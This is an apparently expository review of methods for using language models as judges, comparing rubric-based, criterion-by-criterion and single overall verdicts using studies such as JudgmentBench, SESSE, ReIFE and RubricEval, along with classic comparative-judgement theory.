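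Using the same criteria may also have given the judges a shared bias. With overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges preferred GPT-5.2. With the criteria, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first, but GPT-5.2 had written the criteria, and one of the three sample responses it saw while writing them was its own. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare any of the rankings with human judgements, so the study does not show whether the judges are right. Seven of the nine researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiá-4, both a judge and one of the ranked models.

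### The arguments these designs share

Supporters of these methods argue that narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. Checking the spelling of names takes less judgement than rating fluency, so a weaker model may be good enough. Prosa fits this argument, since Gemini 3 Flash produced the same final ranking as GPT-4.1 for about $2 per model instead of $7. Branch-Solve-Merge also helped Llama-2-70B more than GPT-4. But the small models in the CheckEval study agreed with each other far less than the large ones, so the judge's ability still matters.

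Yes-or-no questions also leave less room for judges to interpret a scale differently. Two judges can notice the same faults in a summary, yet one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. Chen, Han and colleagues cite studies in which checklists raised agreement between human raters too. Some ambiguity remains, however. CheckEval asks whether a reply's message is clear and easy to understand, and judges can disagree about how clear it must be to get a "yes". Lee, Kim and colleagues also point out that a long text may be clear in one half and muddled in the other, so that neither answer describes it well.

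Separate results can also show where a text went wrong. In one CheckEval example, a chatbot gives a vague reply about a concert so bad that audience members sued the band. G-Eval gives the reply 2 out of 5 for naturalness, with no explanation. CheckEval gives it 0.88, because the reply passes seven of the eight questions shown and fails the one about whether each sentence relates to the topic. A developer can then decide whether that fault matters.

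Written criteria also make mistakes in the grading standard easier to find. One of DeCE's criteria required an answer to cite either of two named court cases. An expert noticed that other cases could establish the same principle and reworded the criterion to accept them.

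## The case for a single overall judgement

Splitting a judgement into criteria assumes that someone can list what makes a text good before reading it. Supporters of a single overall judgement doubt that this is possible for complex work. A memo to a client can cover every required point, cite the right clauses and still fail because it buries the one risk the client needs to act on. An experienced lawyer would probably notice, whether or not a rubric mentioned it. Even if the rubric gains a criterion for buried risks, the next memo may fail in a way nobody has listed.

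The value of one quality can also depend on another. A weighted sum gives good style the same points whether or not the argument is sound, yet polished writing can make a false argument more misleading. Raters may also fail to score criteria separately. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) cites research on the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria. A rater using a rubric may then record the same overall judgement several times, which takes longer than recording it once.

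A further argument is that people compare two works more reliably than they score one. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, point out that people interpret the numbers on a scale differently. Two teachers who disagree about marks may still agree on which of two essays is better.

### From Thurstone to essay marking

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave comparison a mathematical basis in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He treated each impression of an object as a number that varies around a typical value:

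$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical impressions of the two objects, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are how much those impressions vary, and $r$ is the correlation between the variations. The share of comparisons that the first object wins determines $x_{12}$, which is 0 at 50% and 0.67 at 75%. In the simplest case, where both impressions vary by one unit and $r$ is zero, an essay that wins 75% of its comparisons with another is about 0.95 units better.

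The formula shows one way comparing could beat scoring. A judge in a generous mood overrates both essays, so $r$ is positive and part of the error cancels. If $r$ is 0.5, the typical error in the difference falls from 1.41 units to 1. But Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He thought it safe to assume an $r$ of zero for complex objects such as handwriting. If $r$ is zero, comparing loses this advantage, although it still avoids differences in how people use a scale.

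Thurstone required the researcher to specify which attribute people should compare, such as weight or general excellence. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929), he insisted that any measurement describes only one attribute of an object. His method therefore supports comparing texts, but it works just as well on one criterion as it does overall.

Pollitt brought the method into educational assessment, according to Bramley and Wheadon, in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. Experts see two pieces of work at a time and pick the better one overall. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then turns the wins and losses into a score $\theta$ for each piece:

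$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

If text A scores one point higher than text B, A should win 73% of their comparisons. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays. They reported a reliability of 0.97, meaning that only 3% of the variation in scores came from measurement error. They also describe Pollitt's objection that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity, or measuring the right thing.

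The reliability of 0.97 is probably too high. A computer used earlier results to choose each new pair, and Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that this procedure inflates reliability. Good results may also come from giving each essay many judgements instead of one mark. After analysing 101 datasets from several disciplines, Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, but ten examiners' marks for each essay would also be more reliable than one. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* examines this question using 150 school essays.

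### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released JudgmentBench in May 2026 with Snorkel AI, a data company, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey supplied 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview, each with a rubric written by legal experts. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, which add points for required content and deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

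Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt asked for the same level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the levels close together. When they checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it ranked the excellent answer above the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one above the intermediate one in 67.

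The 51 practising lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, without ties. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Lawyers' results | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
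| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for an individual lawyer, because they pool the judgements of about 17 lawyers per task. If each lawyer independently picks the intended winner 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each picks it 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64%. The pooled result matters to someone who can collect many judgements, but for someone with one reviewer the relevant gap is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

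Both answers earned the same rubric points in about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. The rubrics may therefore have covered little about nuance or judgement. This fits the argument that lists leave things out, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these particular lists did not suit this test.

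JudgmentBench cannot show that legal quality is hard to capture in a list, because the researchers created the quality levels from a list of six qualities. A rubric that scored those same six qualities was an obvious alternative to test, but the study did not include one.

### Length and experience

The answers intended to be better were also almost always longer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons.

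To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with these replacements. The rate at which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose the excellent answer gains $L$ points when it is longer and loses $L$ points when it is shorter, while its other merits add $Q$ points. Then 50 + $Q$ + $L$ = 70.3 and 50 + $Q$ − $L$ = 43.7, so $L$ is 13.3 and $Q$ is 7.0. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time.

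That is much closer to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures cover different sets of judgements and rubric scores may also depend on length. Some of the effect could reflect real quality, since the longer replacements may have covered more legal exceptions. Even so, the experiment leaves considerable doubt about how much of the comparisons' lead came from recognising better legal work.

Lawyers with four to seven years' experience picked the intended winner in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. The lead of comparisons over rubrics was 19 points in the first group and 5 in the second. This also fits poorly with the idea that comparisons capture what only experienced professionals notice. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be chance. Those lawyers may also have disagreed with the intended order or cared less about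 length.

### Model judges on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues had eight language models both compare answers and fill in the rubric. All eight put more pairs in the intended order when comparing answers. The table shows five of the models.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
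| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Three of these models recovered the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. This does not show that they judge legal work better, because a judge with a strong preference for long answers would get nearly every pair right. The two Claude models may also have recognised features of a related model's writing. The experiment with longer weak answers might have shown whether the models were relying on length, but it tested only the lawyers.

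GPT-5.4's poor rubric results came largely from the combination rule, which subtracted deductions from points awarded. The average points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. Its deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer answers give a judge more chances to find faults.

Ignoring the deductions removed the gap between the methods in GPT-5.4's pooled results. Each of the 30 tasks has three pairs of levels, or 90 pairs in all. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's average rubric scores put 64 pairs in the intended order, the same number as its pooled comparisons. Ignoring the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so the deductions do not explain the lawyers' results. But GPT-5.4's scores on the criteria contained about as much information about the intended order as its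 overall comparisons did, and the deductions obscured that information.

### Comparing texts and splitting the judgement are separate choices

Lawyers using a rubric scored one answer at a time and divided the judgement into criteria. Lawyers making comparisons saw two answers and gave one verdict. The methods therefore differ in two ways at once, and JudgmentBench covers only two of the four possible combinations:

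| | One overall judgement | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer at a time** | Not tested | Rubrics, 54.2% |
| **Two answers side by side** | Comparisons, 66.9% | Not tested |

DnA-Eval and Branch-Solve-Merge belong in the empty cell at the bottom right, since their judges see both answers while scoring each criterion. These methods could share the benefit if it comes from seeing two answers together, but not if it comes from leaving the judgement whole. Experiments that keep the judge model fixed and change only the splitting are better evidence of which explanation is right. A rubric does not have to split a judgement, because a holistic rubric describes whole answers on a single scale.

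The way the researchers built the answers could also have favoured an overall verdict, because all six qualities rose and fell together. A judge never had to weigh a precise but shallow answer against a deep but careless one. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to test answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Comparisons still did better, putting 58% of pairs in the intended order, against 45% for rubrics. They did not repeat this test with lawyers.

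### Getting more out of a single verdict

If a capable model has already learned to recognise good writing, long instructions should add little. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., AAAI 2025) presents evidence for this. The study compared three prompts on eight datasets in which people had rated texts on 34 criteria, from fluency to logical correctness. One prompt asked only for a quality score, another also named the criterion, and the most detailed one defined the criterion and described each score.

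Across six judges, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.30 with the plain prompt to 0.34 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.36 when it included the full description. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, the full description raised the correlation only from 0.468 to 0.469. It raised the correlation by more than 0.05 for the small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral, but lowered it for Phi-3.

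Descriptions were more useful for unusual criteria. On one set of stories, where the criteria included how well a story follows common sense, they raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.34. But on insightfulness, they lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.34, perhaps because the written definition differed from what the human raters had in mind.

Murugadoss and colleagues also scored each text without a prompt, using its perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated with human ratings more strongly than prompted scores did (0.51 against 0.44). A high correlation on these criteria is therefore weak evidence that a judge has followed its instructions.

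These results are stronger evidence against long descriptions than against splitting the judgement by criterion. People had rated each criterion separately, and even the prompt that only named a criterion asked for a score on that criterion alone. The judge models are also several generations old. Some instructions clearly help, as Zeng and colleagues' general rules did for GPT-4 on LLMBar.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in overall verdicts, using five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The table gives the five judges' average agreement with the answer key on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

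| Method | Calls | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Scores on five criteria, then a verdict | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders, with a tie if they conflict | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning and criteria, in both orders | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The last method produced the largest gains on MT-Bench. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%, the best result of all, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Asking for scores on five criteria helped little by itself, but this did not test DnA-Eval, because the judge scored everything in one call and chose the verdict itself.

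Swapping the order lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs a tie, but it always counts as an error on LLMBar. This is a reason to fit the rule for combining the two orders to the task. A developer who must choose one answer could average the scores from both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of declaring a tie.

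More agreement did not always mean less bias. Soumik had each judge compare short answers with padded versions that added no new facts. With the method that gave the best MT-Bench results, four of the five judges shifted towards the padded answers. GPT-4o had been almost neutral, but with this method it chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, by 28 percentage points.

The largest bias was toward formatted text. When the same content appeared both as plain prose and with headings and lists, four judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this preference in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not remove it. Soumik recommends giving answers the same formatting before a judge compares them.

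### What rubrics offer that a preference does not

Supporters of rubrics can accept that comparisons rank texts better and still want separate criteria. A preference shows which of two drafts is better, but the better draft may still omit a filing deadline. A law firm that needs every draft to mention the deadline can make that a criterion, see which drafts fail and check the judge's answer against the text. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics allow this kind of audit and combined preferences do not.

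Rubrics are also easier to reuse than preferences. Having experts write the criteria is expensive, but a judge can then apply them to a new system's answers without comparing those answers with another system's. Preferences between two existing systems can't be used to evaluate a third until someone compares it with at least one of them.

For this kind of checking, the many tied scores in JudgmentBench are not necessarily a failure. If an excellent answer and an intermediate one both mention the required deadlines, they should get the same points for doing so. Such a rubric ranks the answers poorly but may still correctly show that both meet the requirement. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by having raters consult a rubric before making an overall comparison.

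## Is decomposed judging more accurate than a single verdict from the same model?

Two kinds of experiment test the effect of splitting a judgment into parts more directly than JudgmentBench does. The first compares decomposed judging with one overall verdict from the same model. So far, a single forced choice between two answers has usually done as well as decomposed judging or better. The second also keeps the criteria fixed and varies only whether the judge applies them in separate calls or all in one, and its results so far conflict.

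### Questions built from the judge's own mistakes

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, tested a method they developed at Apple, which replaces one verdict with many small votes. It needs no extra training, but it does need labelled examples:

1. The judge compares 1,985 labelled pairs from RewardBench, and a program collects the pairs it gets wrong.
2. The judge turns these errors into questions that each have a condition, for example "If the request is dangerous, which answer refuses more clearly: A, B or not applicable?"
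3. A program sorts the questions into 25 groups by similarity and moves a varied selection to the top of each group.
4. The judge writes a general condition for each group and merges groups that duplicate one another.
5. For each new pair, the judge selects the groups that apply and answers up to ten questions from each. Every A or B is one vote, and equal votes are a tie.

The baseline was a single verdict given after written reasoning, and the test set was the other 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The first two numeric columns exclude pairs on which SESSE tied.

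| Judge | Single verdict | SESSE | Share of pairs SESSE tied | Single verdict on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% | 66.7% |

The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash is not statistically significant, but the other two are. Leaving out ties also makes SESSE look better. If each SESSE tie counts as half a correct answer, the gaps over all 1,000 pairs are 1.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.3 for each of the other two.

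Lee and colleagues suggest that ties mark truly ambiguous pairs. This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better than Qwen2-VL-7B. Qwen's single verdicts were almost as accurate on the tied pairs as on the rest, so its votes often cancelled out on pairs it could judge with a single verdict.

SESSE had an advantage over the single verdict because its questions came from labelled pairs in the same benchmark. Better questions would probably not have closed the gap for Qwen. Its best accuracy stayed at 66.3% with questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the limit seems to be how well the judge answers them.

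SESSE makes about 282 calls per pair with ten questions per group. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its 93.3% with two questions per group, which would still take about 56 calls per pair if the number of calls falls in proportion.

The overall figures don't show the large changes in both directions on safety. On a RewardBench subset of requests that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to explicit questions about refusing. On another subset, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, accuracy fell by 27.1% in relative terms because the judge applied safety questions to safe requests.

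### Fifteen methods and 25 models

SESSE is only one method, tested on one test set. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) compared 15 methods, each with the same 25 open models, on pairs from LLMBar, MT-Bench and InstruSum. Every model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. None of the labels are ties, so guessing would score 50%.

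The table gives average accuracy across the 25 models for five of the methods.

| Method | LLMBar, ordinary pairs | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| List criteria, then one verdict | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Criteria in separate calls | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
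| Criteria in one call | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| Majority of nine reasoned verdicts | 74.9% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |

The single-verdict prompt comes from Zeng and colleagues and includes rules against known biases, so it is probably a stronger baseline than DnA-Eval's direct scoring.

Judging the criteria in separate calls gave the best result of all 15 methods on the ordinary LLMBar pairs and on MT-Bench. Its average is low mainly because it did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs. On the other three sets, it averaged 70.6%, compared with 70.5% for a single verdict.

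This is plausibly because the worse answer in an adversarial pair may be better in clarity, detail and tone, and worse only at following the instruction. Several minor criteria can then outweigh the one that matters, while a judge giving a single verdict can reject an answer for one serious fault. Stronger models had the same problem. Using the best of the 25 models for each method, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 73.0% with separate calls and 83.1% with a single verdict.

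In ReIFE, listing criteria before giving one verdict raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant gain. This agrees with the earlier LLMBar results, in which GPT-4 did better when it had criteria to look for than when it scored each criterion separately. But ReIFE's final choice appears to come from the model rather than from a weighted sum, so the experiment does not test DnA-Eval's calculator.

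Separate calls made the judges more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in the two orders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 with separate calls and 0.46 with a single verdict. On the adversarial pairs, the judges were also more consistent with separate calls, but less accurate.

Weaker models tended to gain more from a change of method, but the researchers measured this by taking the best of 14 alternatives for each model, which partly selects for luck. The result is also weak evidence about splitting the judgment in particular. In the SESSE experiment, the two weaker judges lost the most.

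### One criterion per call, or the whole list at once

A developer using a checklist must still choose whether to ask each question in its own call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, built a benchmark of 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a response and one criterion. The judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. The table gives balanced accuracy on a sample of the items.

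| Format | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion per call, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

When the judges reasoned first, checking each criterion in a separate call added 11.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 7.5 for Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge checking many criteria in one call may overlook some. Reasoning alone added 7 to 9 points. For Qwen, reasoning about the whole checklist in one call did slightly better than separate calls without reasoning.

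However, the researchers chose the items in a way that favours separate calls. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged all the criteria in each checklist together, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The remaining criteria therefore include a high proportion that models misjudge when given the whole checklist.

Suppose each of the four models errs on 10% of criteria in either format, and the errors are all independent. On the criteria where the four whole-checklist verdicts conflict, a model's whole-checklist verdicts are right only 71% of the time, while its separate verdicts are still right 90% of the time. Selecting those criteria is enough to create a 19-point gap between two equally accurate formats. The actual effect must be smaller, because some criteria are hard in any format and so real errors overlap.

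The way the labels were made also gives separate calls an advantage. The same four models judged the disputed criteria again, this time with one criterion per call and with reasons. When all four agreed, their answer became the label and the item joined the "easy" set. GPT-4.1 later scored 95.7% on easy items in this format, which mostly shows that it repeated its earlier answers.

Where the four models still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the item using the four models' reasons. If their verdicts matched, the item joined the "hard" set. These items allow a fairer comparison because the four models had disagreed in both formats. With reasoning, separate calls scored only 4.2 points higher than the whole checklist for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 points higher for Qwen. On hard criteria about system prompts, which hold a developer's standing instructions, the whole checklist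 scored higher, by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.1 for Qwen.

Many models scored poorly on the hard items even with one criterion per call. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The highest score, 84.8%, came from o3, which had helped set the labels.

These scores are also low partly because of how the items were selected. When four yes-or-no verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, so the four models' average accuracy on that item can't exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, and it would probably do better on an ordinary checklist. The labels are imperfect too. Two people who checked 160 items from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of the labels.

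Pan and colleagues also found that the judges' scores moved closer together. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 each graded the same responses from a small model. When the judges read whole checklists without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the range was 62% to 74%, so the gap fell from 25 points to 12. Both changes were made together, so the result doesn't show how much the separate calls contributed. It also doesn't show which judge's scores were most accurate.

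### The same choice tested against human labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* avoids these selection problems because the researchers sampled the texts before any judging and used human labels. Its main language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. Each judged 5,003 combinations of text and criterion twice, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in one call.

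| Judge | Accuracy change with whole rubric | Same, without learner essays | Cost, one criterion per call | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Testing three judges on nine test sets gave 27 comparisons between using the whole rubric in one call and using separate calls. In 16 of them, the data were precise enough to show that the two methods differed by less than 5 points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a statistically significant difference. Using the whole rubric was about 6 points better for Luna and Gemini on essays by people learning English. Separate calls were 5.3 points better for Luna on long answers to questions and 4.5 points better for Gemini on chatbot replies. Only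 the two essay results remained significant in the main analysis after correcting for running 27 tests.

The judges marked these essays far more harshly than people did. Accuracy on the essays rose because reading the whole rubric made two judges a little less harsh. Luna's average mark moved from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05 below, but its accuracy still reached only 20%.

Two of the nine sets use yes-or-no criteria, which makes them the closest match to RubricEval. They cover chemistry answers and replies to health questions. All six comparisons on these two sets fell within the 5-point margin.

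Luna's verdicts differed between the two formats on 24.3% of the combinations, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. But repeating an identical whole-rubric request also changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of their verdicts, respectively, in a sample of the texts, so more than half of the apparent effect of the format is ordinary variation between runs. The rest improved verdicts about as often as it made them worse.

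RubricEval's 11.7 points thus probably greatly overestimates what separate calls add on ordinary texts. Separate calls may have a smaller benefit for some models. In ReIFE, which used models from 2024 and earlier, they were 2.8 points better than judging all the criteria in one call. The rubrics in the decision-models study had at most ten criteria, so separate calls may also matter more for longer checklists. The two runs in that study were eight days apart, and the providers could have updated the models in between.

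Judging each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by less than it raises the number of requests. It took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all together, but cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. For Gemini, the cost per criterion rose from about 0.23 cents to 0.41 cents. The researchers think the main reason is that a judge writes out its reasoning for every criterion in either format. Some providers also charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats from one request to the next. DeepSeek's ratio is less reliable because a reseller sent the two runs to different mixes of suppliers.

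### The dilution argument

There is also a theoretical case for separate questions. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show that one overall verdict carries very little information about any single criterion. They assume that a judge comparing texts A and B on one criterion prefers A with probability

$$P_{\text{separate}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A is on that criterion, $\beta$ is how sensitive the judge is to such differences, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the judge gives an overall verdict instead, the probability is

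$$P_{\text{overall}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha \Delta + Z)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the criterion's weight and $Z$ is the weighted sum of the differences on all the other criteria.

Suppose a rubric for stories has ten equally weighted criteria. Story A is one point more original than story B, the stories are equal in every other way, and $\beta$ is 1. A judge asked only about originality prefers A 73% of the time, but one asked for an overall verdict prefers A only 52.5% of the time, barely above chance. If B is slightly better on the other criteria, the overall verdict will usually go to B and won't show that A is more original.

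Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which describes how precisely observations can estimate an unknown quantity. In the example, about 79 overall verdicts give as much information about the difference in originality as one separate verdict on originality. For small differences, the number approaches 100. In general, an overall verdict on $K$ equally weighted criteria gives about $1/K^2$ as much information about each criterion as a separate verdict does.

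This matters in training, where a model has to learn which quality earned the reward. Motwani and colleagues had a small model compare its own stories on one criterion at a time, and added new criteria as training went on. Human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This result supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of dilution, because the method also uses comparisons instead of scores and introduces criteria gradually. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, performance on it kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

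The theorem does not show that separate questions are better at finding the overall winner. Finding the winner requires the weighted sum of the differences, and an overall verdict depends on exactly that sum. In the same model, when two stories are close in quality, one comparison estimates a difference between them with a variance of roughly $4/\beta^2$. Averaging ten such estimates, one per criterion, gives an estimate of the overall difference with a variance of $4/(10\beta^2)$. Asking for the overall verdict ten times gives the same variance, provided the ten verdicts are independent.

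Separate questions may still be more accurate for two reasons. Narrow questions may be easier to answer, which would mean a higher $\beta$. Answers to different questions may also share fewer errors than repeated overall verdicts do. Both reasons are plausible but have to be tested by experiment.

### Gains that come from breaking ties

Some reported gains may come from breaking ties rather than from better judgement. A judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10 will often give both answers the same score, and if the answer key has no ties, each tie counts as an error. Suppose a judge scores the better answer higher in 60 pairs out of 100, scores the worse one higher in 20, and ties on the other 20. Its agreement is 60%. Tossing a coin for each tie would raise that to 70% on average, even though the judge's scores would be the same.

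Summing several scores also makes ties less common, even when the scores are random. Suppose a judge picks 7, 8 or 9 at random with equal probability. Two single scores will match 33% of the time, but two sums of five scores will match only 15% of the time. Weighting the scores unequally makes ties even rarer.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and responses. Their overall ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied from run to run.

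A judge can produce fewer ties and still be less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared marking each criterion true or false with scoring it from 0 to 10, and used the totals to train other models. The 0-to-10 scale reduced ties between responses in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it lowered accuracy on individual criteria in all four settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Models trained with that judge still did better with the 0-to-10 scale in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the finer distinctions between responses, which give the training method more to learn from.

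DnA-Eval's results fit the tie-breaking explanation. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 did better with decomposition than with direct scoring, but worse once the comparison included pairs that people had called ties. On the untied InstruSum pairs, Mistral-7B's direct scoring did so much worse than guessing that many of its failures were probably tied scores. Branch-Solve-Merge counts conflicts between the two answer orders as ties, so it may also have benefited from producing fewer ties.

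In SESSE and ReIFE, the baseline judge had to pick a winner, so there were few or no ties for decomposed judging to break. Decomposed judging also brought no overall gain in accuracy. This is what the tie-breaking explanation predicts, although these experiments also differ from DnA-Eval's in other ways.

Breaking a tie can still reflect a real difference. If two summaries both get an 8 overall but one contains a wrong date, a separate score for accuracy may reveal it. Researchers could check this using only the pairs whose overall scores tie. If the decomposed judge picks the answer that people prefer in about half of those pairs, its extra precision is noise, but if it does so in 70%, the separate criteria are picking up a difference that the overall scores missed. For a fairer comparison, researchers could also let the baseline use decimals or ask it to choose a winner whenever its scores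 are equal.

### What equal-computation tests would show

A fair test would give both methods the same model, the same budget and the same rule for ties. One version of the judge would use the budget for repeated overall verdicts, and the other would use it to judge separate criteria. If judging separate criteria were more accurate, the improvement would come from splitting the judgment. If the two did equally well, any gain over a single verdict would come from asking more often, and a developer who needs only a winner could skip writing criteria. A third version could use the whole budget for longer reasoning before one verdict. The budget should be measured in tokens or money because the number of calls is a poor measure of cost.

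No study described here runs this test in full, but several come close. In the Branch-Solve-Merge experiments, repeated verdicts alone produced most of the gain on writing questions. In ReIFE, the majority of nine reasoned verdicts was 2.6 points more accurate than judging each criterion in a separate call, but no better than one verdict without reasoning, so repetition does not always help either. In a related comparison, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that on one dataset, judging with an undivided rubric was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking an answer claim by claim, and used fewer tokens.

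Such a test would also need more data than most of these studies have. If one method is truly 3 percentage points more accurate, and exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the pairs, researchers would need about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. FairEval and LLMBar each contain far fewer.

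## What should be split: the criteria, the answer, the reference or the text?

Studies of decomposed judging can disagree partly because "decomposition" refers to several operations. DnA-Eval splits the standard into criteria, while FActScore splits the answer into claims. DeCE splits a reference answer into required points to score recall, and some methods for long texts judge one passage or step at a time. Each operation makes some faults easier to find but misses others.

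| What the judge splits | What it checks | What it can miss |
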